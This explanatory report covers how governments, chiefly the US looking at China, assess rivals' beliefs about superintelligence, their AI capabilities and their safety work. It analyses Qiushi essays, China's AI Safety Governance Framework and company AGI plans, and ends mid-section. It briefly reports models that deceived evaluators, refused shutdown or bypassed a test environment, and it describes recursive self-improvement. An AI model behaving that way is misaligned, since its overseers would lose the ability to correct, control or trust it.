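# Intelligence on foreign views of superintelligence: how governments learn what rivals think, what their AI models can do and how safe they are

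## The questions a government asks about foreign AI

Intelligence on foreign AI is a government's effort to learn what other states and their companies think about advanced artificial intelligence, what their systems can do and how well they control those systems. Governments use the same agencies and methods that they use to track missile or nuclear programmes, but they also do much reading and testing that anyone with an internet connection could do. Most of the public record concerns US intelligence on China, but any government could use these methods, and China presumably asks much the same questions about the United States.

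### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human experts across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the differences have practical consequences once a definition goes into a law or an instruction to an intelligence agency. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems good enough to do AI research could improve their successors, which would then do the research better still. Researchers call such a rapid rise an intelligence explosion and disagree about how likely it is.

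A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it now. The term also covers models that a company has built but not released, which are the ones an intelligence agency most wants to know about.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so they are worth stealing. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone, including a foreign government, can download these "open-weight" models.

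Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Analysts measure it in operations (single arithmetical steps) or in chips. For a sense of scale, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for one model (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. For systems more capable than humans, this is an open research problem, and there is no consensus on how hard it is.

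### A word with two meanings

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, takes its definition of the new term from the existing statutory definition of AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Film recommenders and spam filters would seem to qualify.

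As *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) pointed out, researchers already use the word for something much narrower, so confusion is likely. An example came up within weeks. In October prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, responded that the incident showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered to national security. If he was using the word as researchers do, he meant that nations are racing to build machines far beyond human ability, but if he was using it as the order does, he meant that they compete in AI. Clayton may well believe the stronger claim too,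 but his statement isn't evidence that he does.

The order applies only to new non-statutory documents from the executive branch, so a bill in Congress that mentions AGI still means AGI, and an agency report from the spring of 2026 still uses "AI". The intelligence agencies' next annual threat assessment may use "Super Intelligence" throughout even if no one in those agencies has changed their mind. An analyst in Beijing who compared word counts across the two years could mistake the new wording for a change in views. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition. The old meaning applies until Congress or the president replaces it.

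### Capability and intention

Intelligence officers distinguish between what a rival can do and what it intends to do. Capability in AI depends on chips, power stations, trained engineers and working models. Most of these take years to build up, and some are visible from space. Intentions depend on what a few people think and can change within hours. Military planners have often dealt with this by preparing for whatever the enemy could do. This guards against surprise, but it is expensive and assumes that any rival who can do harm intends to.

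The choice of AI policy can depend on whether a rival lacks the means to build superintelligence or the desire to build it. If it wants superintelligence but lacks the chips, export controls on chips directly restrict what it needs. If it has the chips, but its leaders think superintelligence is a fantasy or too dangerous to build, controls would mostly slow its ordinary commercial AI, and loud talk of a race might persuade those leaders to join one.

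A model's capabilities also only partly determine what a country can do with it. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to work fastest. This is persuasive for targeting or logistics, but much less so for superintelligence, where the worry is that AI systems doing AI research could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.

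### Secrets and mysteries

Analysts also distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the test scores of an unreleased model. Another government can learn it with enough effort or one well-placed source. A mystery is a question nobody can yet answer, such as when a Chinese laboratory will build AGI. Spies cannot find out the date because nobody in the laboratory knows it. Confusing the two wastes money and invites false precision, since analysts will generally supply a date if officials demand one.

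The questions a government might ask about a rival's AI fall into three groups: beliefs and intentions, capabilities, and the state of safety work. For each one, the table gives a decision the answer would change and the kind of question it is.

| Subject | Question | What the answer would change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and intentions | Do the rival's leaders think superintelligence is possible, and soon? | Whether to expect a crash programme; whether warnings will find a listener | Secret |
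| | Has the state made AGI a goal, with money and an organisation behind it? | The pace of one's own development | Secret |
| | Do its leaders fear losing control of AI enough to accept limits? | Whether to offer negotiations, and about what | Part secret, part mystery |
| | What would they do with a long lead? | How much risk to run in order to stay ahead | Mystery |
| | What would they do if they thought the other side was about to win? | How heavily to guard data centres; how much progress to announce | Mystery |
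| Capabilities | What can the best unreleased model do? | The pace of one's own development; spending on cyber defence | Secret |
| | How many advanced chips does the rival have, and where did they come from? | The scope and enforcement of export controls | Secret |
| | How much of its AI research do AI systems already do? | How much warning to expect before a jump in capability | Secret |
| | Has it stolen weights or training methods? | Security rules for domestic laboratories | Secret |
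| | When will it reach AGI? | The timing of nearly everything else | Mystery |
| Safety | What dangerous behaviour have its developers found in their own models? | Whether to propose an exchange of test results | Secret |
| | Who can stop a training run, and has anyone done so? | How much a promise to pause would be worth | Secret |
| | How well does it guard its weights against third parties? | Whether to share security methods | Secret |
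| | Will its next model do what its developers intend? | Whether to treat the rival's success as a danger to everyone, the rival included | Mystery |

Nine of the fourteen questions are secrets, so an intelligence service has plenty to find out. The capability questions are the easiest group to answer, since only one of the five is a mystery. The question about accepting limits is mixed. A leader may have confided such a fear to colleagues, which makes it a secret, but nobody knows whether that leader would sign an agreement whose terms do not exist yet.

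Some mysteries become secrets over time. Before a training run ends, its developers can only guess what the model will be able to do. Some weeks later they know, and another government can then try to find out. The mystery about alignment is largely the same in every country. If American researchers found that their methods for controlling very capable models fail, a Chinese laboratory using similar methods would probably have the same problem, whether or not it had noticed. A government can therefore learn something about its rival's position from safety research at home, which is rarely possible with missiles. Hastings-Woodhouse puts continuous assessment of how hard alignment is among the top priorities for any state AGI project, though to keep the project itself safe rather than to learn about rivals.

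The entries in the third column don't follow automatically from the answers. A government that learned of weak safeguards in a rival's laboratories could offer to share its own methods, or it could speed up its own work in the belief that the more careful side should reach superintelligence first. The better choice depends heavily on whether the rival would accept limits, so the safety answer is of limited use without an answer from the first group.

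### How agencies collect answers

Agencies sort their sources into what they call collection disciplines. Five matter here:

- Open sources: speeches, laws, research papers, procurement notices, job adverts and commercial data that anyone may read or buy.
- Imagery: satellite and aerial pictures of data centres, power lines and cooling plant.
- Signals: intercepted communications, and data that hackers in government service take from foreign networks.
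- Human sources: anyone who talks, from a recruited agent to a scientist at a conference dinner.
- Technical testing: running a rival's model, or taking apart its chips, to measure what they do.

The first and last of these reveal more about AI than about most subjects, because companies publish papers and sometimes whole models. But Carlos Perez, an analyst at the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models it has not made public, so the true gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Satellite photographs show less than an inspection would, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even inspectors inside a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, inspectors can measure how far the operators have enriched their uranium.

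The law can complicate even the testing of foreign AI. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Defense Department from using systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, though the secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case for research and evaluation (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

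### Who has the job in the United States

The same act contains the clearest statutory instruction so far. Section 1535, in the copy at AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, required the secretary of defense to set up a committee of that name by 1 April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the compromise bill that House and Senate negotiators published before the final votes would require the committee to study the technological, operational and doctrinal paths of America's adversaries in advanced AI, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". The committee's report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027.

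The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the undersecretary for intelligence has a seat. But foreign AGI is only one of its many tasks. The members must also write a policy for the Pentagon's own use of very advanced AI, review the technologies that could lead to AGI, and work out how all this would affect commanders in the field. They already run the armed services, so they are unlikely to spend much time on Chinese training runs.

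A proposal from June 2026 would give the work to full-time staff. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, written for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, called for an analytical cell under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to monitor progress towards AGI by China and other adversaries. The cell would get classified reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and would write a classified assessment at least once a year. It would also judge how well export controls work, and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key people, their supply chains and their "assessed capability timelines". Unlike the other entries, the timelines would be forecasts rather than facts that intelligence could uncover, and the analysts should label them that way.

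The other proposal concerns the Pentagon's annual public report on China's military. In March 2026 With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group that promotes bipartisan national security bills, asked senators to add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI. (The same letter includes almost the exact text of the Harrigan cell amendment, which followed three months later.) The draft requirement for the assessment is the closest thing in the public record to an official list of questions. The Pentagon would have to name the most important Chinese organisations and researchers, and the data centres and energy projects that could speed up their work. It would have to assess methods for spotting large rises in electricity use that might point to AGI development. It would also report on Chinese efforts to obtain chips, model weights and research findings abroad, and on methods for detecting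 and disrupting Chinese AI projects, including the limits of each method.

These remain proposals, and they differ on what AGI is. Harrigan defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, with examples that include chemical, biological and nuclear applications, offensive hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. With Honor Action defines it as AI that performs at or above human level in most cognitive tasks of economic value, or any system that the secretary of defense designates because it could upset the strategic balance with China. Harrigan would also have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI to inform "intelligence collection requirements", the standing lists of what agencies should look for. Analysts using Harrigan's definition would watch weapons laboratories and hacking units, while those using the economic definition would watch which tasks Chinese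 companies automate. The designation clause would also let the secretary count a Chinese system as AGI even if it did not meet the economic definition.

Almost none of these questions are about safety. The adversary clause in the steering committee's text covers technology, operations and doctrine. Harrigan's cell would track capabilities and military programmes, and the amendment mentions alignment only as something American staff and officers should understand. Only the last part of a four-part item in With Honor Action's draft concerns what China is doing to prevent loss of control. Such tasking would do little to help a government decide whether to negotiate over dangerous AI.

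The public output is thin compared with these ambitions. The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, gives AI about a page. The AI section describes China as the most capable competitor, aiming to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, and credits it with talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships that help it spread AI at scale. It also covers the importance of advanced chips and the use of AI in recent wars, and includes one general sentence on the need for humans to keep control of machines. The section doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, what Chinese leaders believe about either, or Chinese safety work.

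The agencies may know more than they published. The assessment is a public document that concentrates on threats in the coming year, and the agencies offer further briefing in classified settings. The assessment shows what they chose to tell the public, which is most of the evidence available to a voter or a foreign diplomat.

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the head of those agencies, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office as members. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates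 in AI*, and its charter includes a review of how the government hears about breaches and hacks. The intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. None of this is an instruction to study what rivals think about superintelligence, although Clayton is well placed to give one.

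Hastings-Woodhouse describes in more detail what a dedicated body might look like. She assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project, a scenario she neither predicts nor recommends. In that scenario, she proposes an intelligence and scenario planning division, perhaps a Defense Department office modelled on the old Office of Net Assessment, which made long-range projections of military and technological trends. The division would use grid data to track the energy use of Chinese data centres, compare the effect of export controls with that of chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers.

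It would also write plans for particular crises: an American pause, a threat of war from a nuclear-armed state that feared losing, a Chinese AGI, the theft of weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. If the United States paused, she would have it tell China and ideally show evidence of the danger that prompted the pause. Whether that would work depends on what Chinese leaders already believe, so the planners would need answers to the first group of questions well before the crisis.

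She worries most about overestimating a rival's progress. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, later came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. She sees a similar risk with China, citing, among other things, the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. People building AGI have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, because a close race justifies going faster. She therefore insists on strict separation between them and the division.

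The argument is sound, but separation from the builders removes only one incentive. An intelligence office also gains budget and attention when the rival looks strong, and it takes more blame for missing a threat than for inventing one. The current American arrangement also goes against the spirit of her advice. Clayton's force does not build AI, but he is responsible both for keeping the United States ahead and for the agencies that estimate how close behind China is. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Cybernews. He may be right, but it is awkward for the person in charge of measuring the gap to have already reached that conclusion.

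## What the Chinese state says about superintelligence

The simplest way to learn what a rival's leaders believe is to read what they and their officials publish. Chinese officials publish a lot about AI but rarely mention superintelligence by name. Analysts have to infer their views from related phrases, such as "loss of control" (失控) or "under human control", and from the standing of whoever used them. They also have fewer other sources to check their interpretations against than they would for most countries. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), a paper by a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, describes China as a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949.

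### Who speaks for the state

The Communist Party directs the Chinese government, so analysts first ask how close an author is to the Party leadership. The table lists the main kinds of text in rough order of that closeness.

| Kind of text | Example on AI | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi Jinping, head of the Party and the state | Speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Sets the line that officials must repeat and work towards; usually too general to enforce |
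| Party and State Council documents, national laws | National emergency plan, 2025; amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Gives duties to ministries and local governments; laws also bind companies |
| *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee | Essay on AI governance, November 2026 | Shows what the Party's editors want officials to read; orders nobody to do anything |
| Ministers' signed essays | Chen Yixin on AI risks, September 2026 | Shows one ministry's priorities and the powers it wants |
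| Regulators' rules and frameworks | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Rules bind companies; frameworks advise them |
| State media commentary | *China Daily* and *Global Times* editorials | Advertises a position that the government can later drop |
| Academics | Articles by university professors | Nothing, though officials may be listening |

This is a rule of thumb, and specialists could argue about the middle rows. A minister's essay may well be a better guide to next year's policy than a *Qiushi* article by an unknown author. Position within *Qiushi* matters too. Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* describes an issue that opened with an extract from a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in January 2026 and carried signed articles on basic research and generative AI further back. The extract belongs in the top row of the table and the articles in the third.

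*China's AI Strategy*, by Di, is an example of the bottom row. It contrasts an American pursuit of breakthroughs with a pragmatic Chinese preference for specialised systems that cover their costs. Many foreigners see Chinese policy the same way, and they may be right, but a professor's article can't confirm it.

A statement's rank is also separate from its legal force. A speech by Xi places no legal obligation on companies, while the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which come from lower-ranking regulators, require any service that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the state. According to Global Times' *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, 868 services had filed by April 2026.

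Lower rows of the table often repeat wording from higher ones. In July 2026 Xi made four proposals about AI, and the second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is 安全可控, usually translated as "safe and controllable". By September the same words had appeared in the preface to a standards committee's framework, and in November they appeared in *Qiushi*. Officials have little choice but to repeat such phrases, so the repetition is weak evidence of what they think, and analysts learn more from what an author adds.

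### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026), published on 16 November 2026, discusses the obstacles to governing AI across borders, the faults of current arrangements, and remedies. One obstacle is that AI risks spread from country to country. The examples are faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake.

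Foreign readers noticed the next sentence, in which Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations, and there may even be major risks to human survival.

The last sentence in the list begins with 更令人警惕的是, roughly "more alarming still", so the author puts this risk above the deepfakes and the weapons. It is also the vaguest item. The author refers to incidents in 2026 when discussing the deepfakes and the attacks on utilities, but gives no example for the claim about frontier models.

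Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The outlet matters as much as the language, because similar words had already appeared in an expert commentary on the website of China's cyberspace regulator, as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports. The commentator explained a new regulatory principle as a guard against threats to human survival and mentioned AI "breaking loose". But an expert commentary on a regulator's website carries much less authority than an essay in the Central Committee's own journal. Xi's remarks about human control carry more authority than either, but they are much milder.

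jacquesthibs notes that some may still read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. There are good grounds for that reading. The byline, Qing Yuan, gives no office or institution and may be a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their own staff. The essay directly quotes Xi twice, with attribution, and neither quotation concerns an intelligence explosion or human survival.

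The remedies don't match the warning either. The essay contains no call to slow down and no proposal to limit systems that improve themselves. Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival blocs can't agree on more for now. That may be realistic, but someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would probably want to start elsewhere.

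The editors seem to stand behind the sentence. On 27 November, eight days after Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the journal's website published Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which reprints the essay's section on obstacles with the survival sentence unchanged. A companion piece, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), reprints the remedies. The editors could easily have cut the sentence if they regretted it, so it is unlikely to have been a slip, but the reprint doesn't show that the Politburo holds the same view.

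### "Explosion" or "burst"

爆发 is the ordinary Chinese word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and also for a sudden surge in sales or creativity. The more literal translation of the researchers' term "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst".

If "burst" is the right translation, Qing Yuan may mean only that AI is improving very quickly, which hardly anyone disputes. "Explosion" would mean that a Party journal has printed a specific hypothesis about AI systems that speed up their own improvement. An official who accepted the hypothesis would expect little warning before a rival pulled far ahead, and might favour either a crash programme or early talks.

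The context favours "explosion". In the paragraph before the one with the disputed word, Qing Yuan writes that advanced autonomous agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessments can't predict the limits of their abilities. Qing Yuan also describes AI acquiring unexpected goals during the 爆发, which fits a process inside the technology better than a boom in the industry. An analyst should still give both translations, though the clause about human survival is just as stark with "burst".

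### Xi's formula and the emergency plan

Xi said at the July conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for close attention to both its intrinsic and its derivative risks, The Straits Times reported. No Chinese statement on the subject has more authority, but it rules out very little. A government could say the same while trying to build superintelligence, if it expected to control the result. The phrase also fits more modest aims, such as keeping a person in charge of each weapon.

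The evidence from November is mostly American. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs. Trump's accounts of Xi's opinions need checking. In September he wrote that Xi seemed to like replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. It said it respected the American wording but kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself. If Chinese diplomats adopt the new term in joint documents, they may do so only out of politeness.

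The national emergency plan of early 2025 lists AI among the fields in which officials must watch for risks. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly, which puts it in the second row of the table. Most of the plan concerns disasters such as earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and its reference to AI could cover a panic over a faked video at least as easily as a model escaping human control.

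### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 the magazine *China Cyberspace* published his essay on AI, whose title and proposals appear in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives his six risks at length. In his order they are:

1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the system.
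2. Cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI.
3. Theft of secrets, including by way of Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Monopoly. Certain countries use blacklists and technology controls, in the name of national security, to hold others back.
5. Strain on social governance, from opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology.
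6. War, with AI's part in the American and Israeli war on Iran as the example.

The list doesn't include AI escaping human control. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen doesn't mention human extinction either. Chen's remedies start with Party leadership and include a platform for supervising AI security and more research on chips and software.

A New York Times article, which Infobae published in Spanish as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), described the essay as the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the paper that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a more domestic example, a fake announcement attributed to Xi that spreads before anyone can deny it.

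Some of this reflects Chen's job, since a state security minister will naturally put hostile foreigners first. The order of his list shows what the ministry will spend its time on, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi thinks about superintelligence. The omission is harder to explain by Chen's job. He was writing two months after the speech on human control and reviewed Xi's statements on AI governance in the same essay, yet he did not include the subject among his six headings.

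### Three versions of a framework

The most explicit official language on loss of control comes from a lower level of government, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, produced the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Versions came out in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework does not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. It also adds a principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control.

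TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps that principle. In 2024 the committee presented its scenario as a possibility that could not be ruled out, but the new preface treats part of it as already observed. It says AI has shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise their own learning and recursively improve themselves, and that whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed human foresight and control calls for attention and vigilance. The committee described this mechanism of an intelligence explosion two months before *Qiushi* printed the disputed word, which is another reason to prefer the stronger translation.

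The rest of the framework is more practical. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, notes that the drafters discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. An appendix covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Each agent gets its own identity and as few permissions as possible, a human must approve risky operations, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when taking it out of service.

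But TC260 also calls innovation and development the first priority. The framework is advisory, and following it depends on testing that is partly missing. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the cyberspace regulator, said gaps in routine professional testing of safety guardrails still needed to be filled.

### One word for safety and security

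Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). On the framework's cover, 安全 is translated as "safety" in the official English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

Translators have to choose whether 安全 means "safety" or "security", and the wrong choice can change what a text seems to be about. The title of People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) could refer to a high level of either. The article begins with national security and quotes Xi on guarding against AI's potential risks to protect it, so "security" is clearly better. Someone who saw only the title, translated with "safety", might take it as evidence of concern about alignment.

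Xi's phrase 安全可控 is harder to interpret because it can mean either "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". "Safe and controllable" AI is AI that people can keep within bounds. "Secure and controllable" technology, in the sense Chinese industrial policy has used for a decade, is technology that foreigners can't tamper with or cut off. The first meaning is more natural in a speech to an international conference. When an official in Beijing repeats the phrase to a chip company, the second is at least as likely.

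The framework puts both meanings of 安全, safety and security, under one heading. In the official English, section 2.1 covers the "inherent safety risks of AI". According to OhmyNews, its clause 2.1.4(c) covers supply cuts caused by some countries' export controls. Counting a chip embargo as an AI safety risk is less odd in Chinese than in English, because a supply that a foreign government can cut off is insecure in the ordinary sense of 安全. To an English reader, it looks like propaganda or a mistake. Calling the risk "inherent" to AI is still a political choice in either language.

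A count of Chinese documents on "AI safety" will therefore be too high if it includes every use of 安全. "Loss of control" is a better search term, but it also has a range of meanings. The cyberspace regulator's guidelines of May 2026 identify "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which could refer to an agent deleting the wrong files.

### Sincere or instrumental

These statements may show that Beijing takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Alternatively, officials may be using such language to win a larger role in global governance, justify tighter control at home, or argue against chip export controls. The texts contain evidence for both readings.

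The best evidence that the regulators are sincere is that they raised the risk early and in specific terms. They wrote the loss-of-control scenario into the framework in 2024 and made it more specific a year later, well before the American warnings of September 2026 drew attention to the subject. All three versions came out in September, and Xinhua reports that the committee released the latest at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, so its appearance ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington may not have been planned around the meeting.

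On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for special vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

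The diplomacy of the same month supports the instrumental reading. *China Daily* described American AI leaders' calls for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *Global Times* argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, thus using the danger as an argument against American restrictions. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering". The next day he called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for a UN-led governance system, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

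Qing Yuan makes a related complaint, that repeated export controls have lowered trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. But the two pieces that *Qiushi*'s website ran on 27 November leave this passage out and keep the survival sentence. If the warning existed mainly to support the case against chip controls, separating them would be a strange decision. (The editors may just have been splitting a long essay into convenient parts, so this counts for a little and no more.)

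The enforcement figures give the most support to domestic control. *筑牢国家网络安全屏障* (Sun, 2026) reports that a campaign against the misuse of AI removed more than 5.61 million items, punished 49,000 accounts and dealt with 2,400 websites and apps. It mainly targeted false information and impersonation. These figures and Chen's first risk fit the argument in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) that China's AI race is inseparable from preserving the Party's control.

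China's rejection of a slowdown, on the other hand, is weaker evidence for choosing between the readings than it seems. A government that did not care about loss of control would reject a slowdown, but a worried government that was behind might too, because a freeze would leave its rival ahead.

The two readings can both be true, since officials can fear something and also find the fear useful. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Judging by these texts, Chinese regulators probably regard loss of control as a real technical hazard, one of many. There is much weaker evidence that Xi and his colleagues expect superintelligence soon, or that they would accept limits on Chinese companies because of it.

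### Evidence that would tell them apart

Analysts need evidence of the Chinese state making sacrifices that it would avoid if its language about superintelligence were only for show. More speeches won't settle whether it is sincere, because officials can easily give them either way.

Binding rules are the easiest to observe. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. But Guangming Online's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) describes the article as writing the national AI development strategy into law and encouraging the use of AI against cyber risks, which fits either reading. Outlook India reports that a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents is being drafted, and this should be more informative. If the standard makes developers test whether agents copy themselves, seize resources or resist shutdown, and a regulator then holds back a profitable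 Chinese model that fails, diplomacy or censorship would not easily explain that decision. If the standard mostly covers identity checks and forbidden content, the domestic-control reading becomes more plausible.

Budgets would also help show whether the state is sincere. Funding for research on controlling advanced models, or for the guardrail testing that Wang Zhiwei found lacking, would be evidence that it is. It would be evidence of insincerity if the testing gap remains in two years while spending on content monitoring has grown. Analysts can find some of this in procurement notices and research grants, though it takes patience.

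Internal instructions would be the most useful source, but they are secret. Officials have less reason to tailor them to a foreign audience. They could show whether drills under the emergency plan ever rehearse for an AI system that its operators can't stop, or only for faked videos and cyberattacks. Training material for Party officials would show whether they learn about an intelligence explosion.

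Public texts can still provide two simple tests. If the survival sentence moves up the table, into a Politburo summary or a speech by Xi, it will have become policy rather than just a line in an essay. If Washington relaxed its chip controls and Chinese warnings about loss of control then faded, opposition to the chip controls probably motivated much of that language.

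## Whether Chinese companies and institutes are pursuing superintelligence

The people who would build a Chinese superintelligence work for companies and research institutes, and they talk about it far more freely than officials do. Their public statements are hard to interpret, because a founder who promises AGI may be describing a plan, raising money or recruiting. Analysts compare these statements with other public evidence, mainly research papers, and still disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI.

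### What the builders say

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, set out a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. He called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Alibaba is a listed company that rents out computing power, so its investors and customers had reasons to like the message. It had stated a similar ambition before. *China’s Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a trillion-parameter model and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model.

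Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone further. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter that Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of quick commercial returns for two years, under a plan called "Touch High" (the full letter is in Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信*, 2026). "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, in the translation by The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. One of the plan's four parts is a "fully self-training" system, which would make its own training data and rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that progress no longer depended on the speed of human engineers. This is recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce knowledge as original as relativity theory. Most researchers would call that superintelligence,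 and Tang expects something beyond it.

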